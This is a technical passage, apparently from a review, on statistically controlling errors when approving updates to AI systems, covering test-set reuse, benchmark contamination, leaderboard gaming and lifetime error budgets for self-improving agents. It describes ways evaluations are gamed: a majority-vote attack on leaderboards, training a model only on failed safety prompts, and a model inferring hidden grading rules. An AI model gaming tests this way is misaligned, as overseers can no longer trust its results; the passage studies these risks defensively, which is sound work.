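The proofs for BAC and BABR assume that the patient population stays the same. They also require test data that the manufacturer collects after proposing the candidate, with a correct diagnosis for each patient. These diagnoses may take a long time to obtain or be unreliable. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for early cancer detection that the company GRAIL is developing. The test's result is counted as correct or incorrect based on whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. A company that proposed a new version each month could have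 30 versions waiting for results. The test's output may also change what patients and doctors do, and therefore who is diagnosed.

Error control can still hold when performance changes over time, provided the same updates remain acceptable throughout. In a simulation of this kind, BAC had only 0.02 bad approvals. In another simulation, each candidate was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. BAC approved 0.82 updates per run, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the fixed version. Feng and colleagues note that errors are hard to define in such conditions, because an update that looks bad this month may be very good the next.

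A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), limits the average loss over time instead of counting bad approvals. The loss measures how wrong the software's predictions are. The software may also *abstain*, or give no prediction, which counts as a fixed loss δ.

The method, called learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves everything, one uses repeated significance tests, one always abstains, and others fall in between. Each strategy has a weight, and the deployed software combines their choices according to these weights. After each period, the method multiplies the weight of strategy j by

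exp(−λLⱼ),

where Lⱼ is its loss in that period and λ is a learning rate, then rescales the weights to add up to one. With λ = 1.6, about the average rate in Feng's simulations, suppose two strategies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period. The better one has 58% of the weight after one period and 96% after ten.

By a standard result, the average loss of such a method with m strategies over T periods is at most

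(λδ + ln(m)/T) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

For ten strategies, 50 periods and δ = 0.15, this formula has a minimum of 0.30, at λ = 0.70. Feng assumes that the population changes by only a limited amount between periods and also excludes versions whose recent results are too poor. The same guarantee then holds with a learning rate almost three times as high, so the software can adopt good updates much sooner.

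The guarantee is weak, however, because it still allows the software in this example to do twice as much harm on average as giving no predictions would. The limit also applies to the average, so good months can offset a very bad one. That may be tolerable for a prediction that a doctor checks, but it would be hard to justify for an AI model that might give dangerous advice to millions of people within a month.

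Feng tested the method on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. A simulated developer retrained a model every quarter to predict deaths in hospital. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, while repeated significance tests and learning-to-approve both gave about 0.08. The database shifts patients' dates at random to protect their privacy, which makes changes over time look smoother than they were.

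A second experiment used restaurant and shop reviews from the website Yelp, where the dates are exact, to predict each reviewer's rating, from one to five, from the text. The average error of a model trained only on reviews from January 2008 rose steadily from 0.85 to 1.15 points. Repeated significance tests did best, with learning-to-approve close behind. A simple policy matched or beat the more complicated one on both data sets, but nobody could have known in advance which simple policy would work. In simulations where the population changed each time a significance test approved an update, repeated testing did poorly, while learning-to-approve adapted by abstaining more often.

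## Automated testing of each new model on the same test set

The policies for medical software require new test data for every update. Many AI developers instead run each version on the same test set, because new labelled examples are expensive. The results influence how developers build the next version, so over time their models can perform better on the test than they do for users.

In continuous integration, a common practice in software engineering, a fixed set of tests runs automatically whenever a programmer submits a change. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does the same for machine-learning models and returns "pass" or "fail". The system calculates how many labelled examples the test set needs to stay reliable when it is reused for each new model, and alerts the user when the examples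 must be replaced.

### Conditions and modes

A test condition can use three quantities: the candidate's accuracy n, the incumbent's accuracy o, and the share d of examples on which their predictions differ. For example, the condition

n − o > 0.02 +/- 0.01 and d < 0.1 +/- 0.01

requires the candidate to be more than two percentage points more accurate than the incumbent while changing fewer than 10% of the predictions. The number after "+/-" is the error tolerance ε, which is how precisely the system must estimate the quantity. The user also chooses δ, the acceptable probability of a larger error, and H, the number of models to test before replacing the test set.

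Suppose the condition is n > 0.8 +/- 0.05. A measured accuracy above 85% meets the condition, and one below 75% does not. Between the two, it is unknown whether the candidate meets the condition, so the outcome depends on the mode. The "fp-free" mode, meant to prevent false positives, rejects the candidate, while the "fn-free" mode, meant to prevent false negatives, accepts it.

The fp-free mode works like a non-inferiority test, and the fn-free mode works like the "no detected harm" rule. Renggli and colleagues recommend fn-free for conditions that guard against unacceptably poor models or sudden changes in behaviour, which they describe as safety concerns. A developer who wants to limit false releases needs the fp-free mode for those conditions instead.

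### How many labels the tests need

By Hoeffding's inequality, a single accuracy test needs

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

labelled examples. With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.05, N is 1,843. If the developers learn nothing from the results, their models do not depend on the test set, and Bonferroni division works as usual. Each of the H tests gets an error probability of δ/H, so

N = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For 32 models, or about one a day for a month, N is 2,536. To keep the developers from learning the real result, the system accepts every model they submit and emails the result to someone else.

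If the developers see each result, they may build one second model after a pass and a different one after a failure. There are then two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on, making just under 2^H possible models in all. Each of these is fixed by a particular sequence of passes and failures, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for it as if the test data were new. The union bound covers all of them if each gets an error probability of δ/2^H, which gives

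N = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

Because 2^H appears inside a logarithm, N grows only linearly with H. In this example, each extra test adds 139 labels, and 32 tests require 6,279 in total. The calculation assumes that developers learn only whether each model passed. If they saw a score with 1,000 possible values, each test would add about ten times as many labels.

The developer can also retire the test set after a certain number of passes, which limits the possible histories. The table compares these options for 32 models.

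| What the developers learn | Possible models | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 2,536 |
| Each result, until the first pass | 32 | 2,536 |
| Each result, until the third pass | 5,488 | 3,565 |
| Each result | 4.3 billion | 6,279 |
| Each result, with a new test set every time | 32 | 81,152 |

The second row describes a built-in option of ease.ml/ci. Until the first pass, the developers have seen only failures, so only one history of results is possible before each test. But the developers need a new test set after each pass, so they need new ones often if models pass often.

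These tests still block many good models. With 6,279 labels, a model with a true accuracy of 86% passes the fp-free test 99% of the time, but one at 84% passes less than 2% of the time, even though it also meets the 80% requirement. Reducing the tolerance to one percentage point would take about 157,000 labels.

The same reasoning applies to the clean-sheet test for a 1% harm rate. For 24 versions and an error budget of 5%, letting the developers see each result raises the number of prompts required from 615 to 1,954. A version with a harm rate of 0.1% then passes 14% of the time instead of 54%.

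### Reducing the number of labels

At a tolerance of one point, the basic method needs 267,385 labels to compare 32 candidates with the incumbent if the developers get no feedback, and 641,684 if they do. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers could produce that many in a day at two seconds per label.

Much of this label requirement again comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how similar the two models are. If their predictions differ on at most 10% of examples, Bennett's inequality reduces the requirement to about 29,000 labels without feedback and 67,000 with feedback. The system can check the 10% condition on unlabelled examples.

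It can also label only the examples on which the models disagree, because the others do not affect the comparison. The researchers calculate that each new model then needs 2,188 labels, which take about three hours at five seconds each. But that calculation uses the error probability for a single test. For a series of 32 tests with feedback, the same formula gives up to about 6,800 labels per model.

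These savings would be smaller for a language model's safety tests. Two versions rarely give identical answers, so a developer has to grade both answers to tell whether one is more harmful. An expert also needs much longer than two seconds to grade, for example, an answer about weapons.

The researchers tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labels for a two-point tolerance, but the optimised version needed no more than the 5,509 available. With feedback after every model, the same data would have supported a tolerance of 2.2 points. All the conditions they tried left the seventh model in use, in line with the test accuracies, although the developers would have preferred the eighth. Because the developers received no feedback during the competition, the experiment shows that the optimised version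 needs fewer labels, but not that the system protects against overfitting.

### Why alpha-spending is not enough

Alpha-spending works only if each test's error rate stays within its assigned level, and reusing test data can break this condition however strict the level is. Suppose a version with a 3% harm rate gives harmful answers to nine of 300 prompts. If the developer trains it to answer those nine prompts harmlessly, the next version may pass all 300 while remaining almost as harmful on other prompts. A stricter level would require more prompts, but the developer could train the model on the failures among those too.

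Even pass or fail results can reveal a lot about a test set if there are enough of them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions to predict hidden labels of 0 or 1. The attacker submits many random predictions, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each example. Each kept submission is right slightly more than half the time, and voting combines these small advantages. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 random submissions, the final vote would score about 61%, even though its accuracy on new examples would be 50%. Bonferroni division among the 1,001 tests would not prevent this false gain, because 61% is about 14 standard errors above 50%. The 2^H calculation would prevent it, because it gives a tolerance of about 30 points for that many tests on 4,000 examples.

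Overfitting can also happen without any attempt to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 random attributes and random labels. The analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the *holdout* (data kept back for testing), then combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the same holdout of 10,000 examples, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50% because the labels were random.

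### Ways to keep test data valid

The simplest remedy is to use fresh data for every test. For example, a developer can simulate new test data for each update. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes private benchmarks built from the scientific papers of each new six-month period. Withholding results takes fewer resources but gives developers less to learn from. The competition platform Kaggle publishes scores on one part of each test set during the competition and uses the rest only for the final ranking.

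Blum and Hardt's method, the *Ladder*, limits what each published score reveals. It publishes a new score only if the score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of five points, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many models the participant submits. By their bound, 10,000 submissions would need about 62,000 labels to keep the total error within ten points with 99.99% confidence, compared with about 347,000 by the 2^H calculation.

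*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. Real competitions often have far less data than these calculations require. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), participants in the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

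The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues compares each result on the developer's own data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the developer's result, revealing only that the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, so the developer cannot gradually reconstruct the test set.

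In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy. But the researchers used less noise than their proof assumes. For 32 questions, a five-point tolerance and 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 4.8 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. A developer with so few models to test would do much better to reveal only pass or fail and use the 2^H calculation.

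### Little overfitting on image benchmarks

All these calculations assume the worst case, in which developers use every result to overfit. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, call this assumption the main limitation of ease.ml/ci, because a more realistic one might require fewer examples.

Evidence from image recognition suggests that ordinary researchers overfit much less. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had reused for almost a decade. They copied the original selection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

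Models that scored higher on the original test sets lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was about 1.1. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If reuse of the test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most feedback to learn from. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder.

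Kaggle competitions gave a similar result. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which public scores predicted the private rankings well, though *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with large gaps between the two. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why reuse often does little damage: researchers who check only whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

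This is reassuring for someone choosing the best of several models, but less so for a developer with a fixed safety limit. The best CIFAR-10 model would have met a 97% limit on the old test and missed it on the new one, even though it ranked first on both.

### Language models and leaked tests

A more direct problem with language models is that their training data may contain the test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let four base models (models before the final stages of training) continue writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced other questions from the same test with their answers. Across its outputs, it reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

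The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked example as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. Two of the other models lost less than two points. This adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked problems anyway. But it shows that contamination can change model rankings, whereas test set reuse barely changed them in image recognition.

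Later training can leak information about tests too. On 9 of 63 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on only one. The 2^H calculation does not account for such leaks, because it assumes that developers learn only whether each model passed the test.

Public leaderboards also let developers choose among many private attempts. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage of submitting several variants, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

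*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, says that the two scores were within the normal margin of error and that any company could submit private variants. But random error is what makes repeated submission worthwhile, since with errors of this size the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Because each copy receives new votes, this is the problem of searching among candidates within one release, and Bonferroni division would work if the provider disclosed every attempt. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires the released model to be identical to the one tested, but this alone does not remove the advantage of choosing the best of many.

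The reassuring findings from image recognition therefore no longer apply to public language-model benchmarks. They may still apply to a private safety test if its prompts stay out of the training data and the developers see only whether the model passed or failed, but these studies did not examine such tests.

Replacing a compromised test can also introduce new errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a widely used programming benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

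## Self-improving systems that must prove each change is an improvement

Some AI systems now propose changes to themselves, such as a new instruction in their own prompt, and keep those that raise their score on a test set. They can make hundreds of these decisions unattended, often using the same few test problems, and each new change builds on the ones already kept. Errors can therefore build up much faster than they do across releases by human developers.

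*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often such changes are mistakes. Small language models solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompts, and the system kept any edit that raised the score on a fixed set of 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the system still adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of these edits brought no gain, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

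PACE's remedy is an e-process that restarts for each edit. It counts only the problems that just one of the two prompts, old or new, answers correctly. The evidence starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 when the new prompt wins and by 0.5 when it loses. The system adopts the edit when the evidence reaches 20, so eight wins without a loss are enough. With this rule, the system adopted at most 0.3 edits per run on average. In runs with one real improvement hidden among the proposals, it adopted only that improvement.

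The resulting 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so 100 useless edits could produce five false releases on average. ZayxShawn also tried a false discovery rate procedure across edits but rejected it because it sometimes missed the real improvement.

### One error budget for a lifetime

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will make it more successful. In *SGM* (2025, revised September 2026), Wu, Yin and colleagues consider such proofs unattainable for systems that learn from noisy data. Their *Statistical Gödel Machine* accepts statistical evidence instead, and limits the chance that any change released over the system's life is not an improvement.

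The system first tries each proposed change on a small screening sample. If the change looks promising, it fixes the candidate, the test and the significance level, then draws fresh data for a confirmation test. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so adopting a useless change counts as a false release even if it does no harm. Because the test tolerates no small losses, bio-creep cannot occur on the measured quantity unless a test gives a wrong result.

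The k-th confirmation test has level αₖ, and the levels must sum to at most the budget δ. A candidate that fails screening uses none of the budget, but one that fails its confirmation test uses that test's full αₖ. The table shows three possible schedules for a 5% budget. The third comes from *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), which builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine.

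| Level of test k | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ / [k(k + 1)] | 2.50% | 0.83% | 0.045% | 0.00050% |
| 6δ / (π²k²) | 3.04% | 0.76% | 0.030% | 0.00030% |
| δ / [3.39 k ln²(k + 1)] | 3.07% | 0.61% | 0.026% | 0.00069% |

The first schedule works because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so most terms cancel and the first n levels add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which never reaches δ. The second works because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6. The third declines more slowly in the long run, but it stays within the budget only if its constant is large enough. Sengupta warns that using 2 instead of 3.39 would use 1.69 times the budget, or about 8.5% instead of 5%.

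To prove the lifetime guarantee, take any history of the system up to test k. Given that history, the candidate is fixed, however the system arrived at it, and the test data are fresh. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it passes with probability at most αₖ. If it is better, it cannot cause a false release. Let F be the number of false releases over the system's life. Adding up the tests gives

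P(F ≥ 1) ≤ E[F] ≤ E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ δ.

The tests do not have to be independent, because the guarantee relies on a union bound. The system may choose the error levels as it goes, provided it sets each test's level before seeing that test's data and the levels never add up to more than δ. If the measure of success stays the same, the incumbent never gets worse, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The 2025 version of the paper also described an e-process that carried evidence over from one candidate to the next, which is invalid for the reason given earlier. In the revised version, the tests restart the e-process for each candidate.

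### Making better use of the budget

This rule is statistically the same as the alpha-spending of Tian and Ramdas, and the two produced identical decisions in the simulations by Wu and colleagues. Tian and Ramdas point out that alpha-spending wastes error budget in two ways. It uses some of the budget on tests of real improvements, as LORD++ does, and it uses the full test level on clearly worse candidates, which pass far less often than that level allows.

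Their *ADDIS-spending* procedure recovers part of this waste. It looks at whether each earlier p-value fell in a window between λ and τ, by default 0.25 and 0.5. The level of test k is

αₖ = δ(τ − λ)γₜ, where t = 1 + the number of earlier p-values in the window,

and the γ's are weights that add up to one. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it lands in the window a quarter of the time. Charging four times the level on those occasions gives the right charge on average. Real improvements are mostly free, as in SAFFRON, and so are clearly worse candidates, whose p-values usually lie above the window.

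The drawback is that every level starts at a quarter of its size under plain alpha-spending. With the weights 6/(π²k²), the first test has a level of 0.76% instead of 3.04%. ADDIS-spending gives test k a higher level than plain alpha-spending once k is more than twice t. If six of the first 23 p-values fell in the window, test 24 has a level of 0.016%, compared with 0.005% under plain alpha-spending. If none did, its level is still 0.76%. The procedure therefore suits long series better than short ones.

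Unlike plain alpha-spending, ADDIS-spending needs p-values that are independent under the null hypothesis. If only nearby tests share data, a modified version treats the most recent p-values as if they had all fallen in the window. Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2023), in *An exhaustive ADDIS principle for online FWER control*, give improved versions that reject at least as many hypotheses under the same error limit. Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026), in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, extend the procedure to overlapping drug trials with several looks at the data. They warn that a shared control group can break the independence assumption. Comparing several AI candidates with the same set of incumbent answers could break it too.

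Another procedure, *online fallback*, works under any dependence among the tests. In its simplest form, when a version passes, the next test receives its own share plus the whole level of the test just passed. If releasing that version was correct, its test could not have caused a false release, so its level can be reused. If the release was wrong, the series already contains an error, and further errors cannot raise the chance of having at least one.

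Under online fallback, version 24 has a level of 4.88% after 23 passes, almost the same as under LORD++. But after a failure, the next version's level drops back to its own share. In the earlier example of five unsafe versions after 23 safe releases, the chance that at least one unsafe version passes is about 4.9%, compared with 8.8% under LORD++. In simulations by Tian and Ramdas, online fallback clearly beat alpha-spending only when the real effects came close together at the start of the series.

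### Simulated self-improvement

Wu and colleagues first tested their rule on a system that tunes a method of numerical integration by choosing how finely to divide the range. The system's score is the share of 36 known integrals it estimates within a set tolerance. The table shows results from 2,000 runs per rule at a tolerance of 10⁻³.

| Rule | Runs with a false release | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
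|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Lifetime budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Every run with a false release included at least one harmful change. The lifetime budget prevented these errors but required 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. A fixed 5% test for each change worked as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the benefit came from confirming each change on more data, not from dividing the budget. At a stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁴, screening alone made no errors and reached the same score as the lifetime budget with less than a third of the evaluations.

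The second experiment used artificial changes, each of which improved the system, made no difference or made it worse by 0.10. A gain of 0.10 means the candidate beats the incumbent in 55% of comparisons. Each run had 40 rounds, with four comparisons for screening and up to 512 for confirmation. The table shows two of the four settings, again with 2,000 runs each.

| Largest gain available | Rule | Runs with a false release | Improvements adopted per run | Final score | Comparisons per run |
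|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% test for each change | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Lifetime budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% test for each change | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Lifetime budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 | 6,737 |

The budget reduced the share of runs with a false release from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20% across the four settings. But it lowered the final score in all four, and when the largest gain was 0.10, it lost three-quarters of the improvement. Nearly all the false releases it prevented were changes with no effect. Even the fixed 5% test adopted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000.

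The simulation makes the fixed test look safer than it might be elsewhere. All the harmful changes were bad enough to detect easily, whereas slightly harmful ones would have passed almost as often as useless ones. The runs were also short. The system checked its e-process only three times per candidate, so a useless change that reached confirmation passed about 1% of the time. After 100 such changes, the chance of at least one false release would be over 60%, while the lifetime budget would keep it at or below 5%.

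### Two steps with a real network

Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on a network that sorts photographs from part of ImageNet into 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they continued training three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates and chose the copy that did best on development data. The confirmation test then compared that copy with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.

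| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Gain on development data | 11.69 points | 0.43 points |
| Gain in the confirmation test | 11.95 points | −0.02 points |
| Images only the candidate got right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Images only the incumbent got right | 954 | 405 |
| Decision | Adopt | Keep the incumbent |

On a final set of 12,804 images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%. The rejected candidate scored 77.39%, so it was probably about as good as the incumbent. A fixed 5% test would have led to the same two decisions. The procedure worked on a real network, but two tests are too few to show any advantage of a lifetime budget.

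The second test drew from the same pool as the first, so some images appeared in both. The guarantee still holds for accuracy on that pool, because each test draws new random samples after the system has fixed the candidate. But over many rounds, a system could overfit to the pool, as developers can when they reuse a test set.

The 2025 version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark. The revised version reports a gain of 1.5 points, based on matched comparisons, and no longer describes it as certified.

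### How the budget runs down

As the levels shrink, real improvements become harder to adopt. Under the first schedule above, the next table shows the chance that a candidate with a gain of 0.10 passes a confirmation test with at most 512 comparisons. The last column gives the highest power any test could have at that level with the same number of comparisons.

| Test | Level | Power of the test used | Highest possible power |
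|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% test | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, test 1 | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Budget, test 2 | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Budget, test 10 | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, test 40 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The e-process is part of the problem, because its bet was too large for gains this small. Wu and colleagues also tried a mixture of six bet sizes, which did even worse within 512 comparisons. By the fortieth attempt, the required level is so strict that 512 comparisons do not contain enough evidence for any test to do well.

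If each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence, the system will eventually stop adopting changes. Suppose each test has only ten comparisons. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent wins all ten with probability 1/1,024, or 0.098%. From the seventh test on, the significance level is below 0.098%, so the system can't adopt even a candidate that wins all ten.

The general proof compares a real improvement with a useless change. Suppose no result is more than C times as likely with the improvement as with the useless change. The useless change passes test k with probability at most αₖ, so the improvement passes with probability at most Cαₖ. Summing over all tests, the expected number of releases over the system's life, including correct ones, is at most Cδ. Because this is finite, the releases eventually stop with probability one. For N comparisons that each end in a win or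 a loss, C is 2^N. With 512 comparisons and a 5% budget (δ = 0.05), the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁵² releases, which is too large to indicate when progress would stop in practice.

The system can avoid this limit by collecting more data for later tests, and the required increase is modest. By the usual normal approximation, detecting a gain of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 620 comparisons at a fixed 5% level, 1,730 at the budget's tenth test and 3,800 at its thousandth. Valid ways of sharing evidence between tests may also help. Restarting the budget would also restore power, but it would void the lifetime guarantee.

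### Later work on self-modifying agents

Sengupta applies the approach to AI agents that edit their own instructions and tools while the language model stays fixed. Before adopting an edit, the agent runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for the edit's effect on the data later used to judge the agent. Each statistical method has a proof, but Sengupta leaves open whether combining them is safe when an agent generates its own data.

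In a trial on 52 programming tasks, this test accepted no edits. The agent solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in a control run with effectively the same configuration. A system that kept any change with a higher score could easily have counted this seven-task difference as an improvement. The test took about 90 minutes per round, compared with seven for the rest of the system, so the full version ran without it.

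Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study the same kind of agent. Their rule is to adopt a change only if it improves performance enough on tasks the agent used to fail and alters performance on its other tasks by no more than a set amount. Each adopted change has a lower bound on its overall gain. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β, the total improvement is at least the sum of these bounds.

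This rule has a performance ceiling above which it accepts no changes, because it counts the whole permitted change on the other tasks as a possible loss. Suppose the permitted change is five percentage points, the evaluation error is two points, and every task is scored as solved or failed. An agent that fails fewer than about 6.7% of tasks then has too little left to gain for any change to be accepted. Cai and colleagues give an alternative rule that instead subtracts the loss measured for each candidate and can accept some improvements above this ceiling. But they prove that, in the worst case, the number of evaluations needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

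Tests on data-science programming tasks illustrated the problem of false blocks. Of 288 proposed changes, only two passed validation on 48 tasks, although between 26% and 39% of the proposals from each method met the targets in a separate evaluation. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 14.6 points from tasks the agent used to fail, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8 points, below the required five. Further runs confirmed that the change improved performance on the separate tasks.

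## AI data analysts that keep changing

An update that makes an AI system more successful at its task can also make it err more often. This happens easily with AI data analysts, which run statistical tests and report the conclusions. An analyst of drug trials that declares success more readily will recognise more of the drugs that work, but will also approve more that don't. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes an AI agent that tests scientific hypotheses and aims for at most 10% false positives. On one biology benchmark, the agent wrongly confirmed 8.2% of false hypotheses when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and 78% when it ran on the less capable Claude Haiku 3.5.

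Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, propose *continual validation*, a release procedure for such systems. They apply it to one analyst that decides whether two drug products are equivalent and another that decides whether to launch a new product feature. The safety criterion is that the analyst must not wrongly declare equivalence or success more than 5% of the time in any tested scenario.

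### Two kinds of error

The analyst's *error rate* is the probability that it declares success in a study when that conclusion is false. The *lifetime risk* is the probability that the developer ever releases a version whose error rate is too high. Even an acceptable analyst reaches some wrong conclusions, so a single one does not count as a false release. Sun and colleagues allow an error rate of 5% and a lifetime risk of 0.5%.

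To keep every decision within 5%, the developer has to allow for the possibility that a bad version is already in use. In the worst case, that version is always wrong. If every good version has an error rate of at most a, the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most

(1 − 0.005) × a + 0.005 × 1.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a = 0.045/0.995, or 4.52%. This is the *validation level*, which each new version has to meet. A developer who accepted a lifetime risk of 1% would need a stricter validation level of 4.04%.

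### The procedure

The developer first lists *null scenarios*, in which declaring success is always wrong. One might have 36 volunteers, a 10% dropout rate and a drug exactly at the limit of what counts as equivalent. For each update, the procedure is then as follows:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its language model, prompts, tools and code.
2. Add scenarios if the candidate uses information that the existing ones do not vary.
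3. Simulate new data sets for every scenario, and run both the candidate and a fixed reference analysis on them.
4. For each scenario, calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's error rate.
5. Release the candidate if every bound is at most 4.52%. Otherwise, keep the incumbent.

The test data are simulated only after the candidate is frozen, so nobody can have tuned the candidate to them. The developer may look at the results and the simulated data afterwards, because the next update will be tested on new data. A stored test set doesn't give this protection, because a version could copy the reference analysis on every stored data set, declare success on all other data sets, and still pass with a true error rate of 100%.

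Each update uses part of the lifetime risk, whether or not it passes, following the 6/(π²k²) schedule from the previous section. After Sun and colleagues set aside 0.1 percentage points for checking the reference analysis, the first update gets 0.24% and the tenth gets 0.0024%. Because a candidate must pass in every scenario, the test in each scenario can use the update's full share.

### Direct and paired bounds

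The direct bound is a *Clopper-Pearson bound* that uses only the number of errors the candidate makes. It comes from exact binomial probabilities and is valid for any sample size. With 500,000 data sets per scenario, a candidate passes the first round if its measured error rate is at most about 4.43%, and the tenth if it is at most about 4.40%. A candidate whose true rate is 4.52% would almost always fail, however many data sets the developer simulated.

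The paired bound compares the candidate with the reference analysis on the same data. Let b be a known upper limit on the reference's error rate, N⁺ the number of data sets on which only the candidate errs, and N⁻ the number on which only the reference errs. The bound is

b + U(N⁺) − L(N⁻),

where U and L are the upper and lower Clopper-Pearson bounds on how often each kind of disagreement happens. The procedure uses whichever of the direct and paired bounds is lower. To pay for this choice, the direct bound gets half of the update's share of the risk, and U and L get a quarter each.

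Suppose the reference has an error rate of 4%, which leaves a margin of 0.52 percentage points, and the candidate makes no errors that the reference avoids. The candidate passes the first round with 1,414 data sets, because if it added errors at a rate of 0.52%, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.06%. A direct test of a candidate with the same 4% error rate would need 28,008 data sets for a 90% chance of passing. Pairing helps less as the two analyses disagree more. If the candidate adds errors in 1.2% of data sets and avoids the reference's errors in another 1.2%, pairing reduces the number of data sets needed by a factor of only about 1.2.

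The reference stays the same for every update, so small increases in the error rate cannot build up from one version to the next the way they do in bio-creep.

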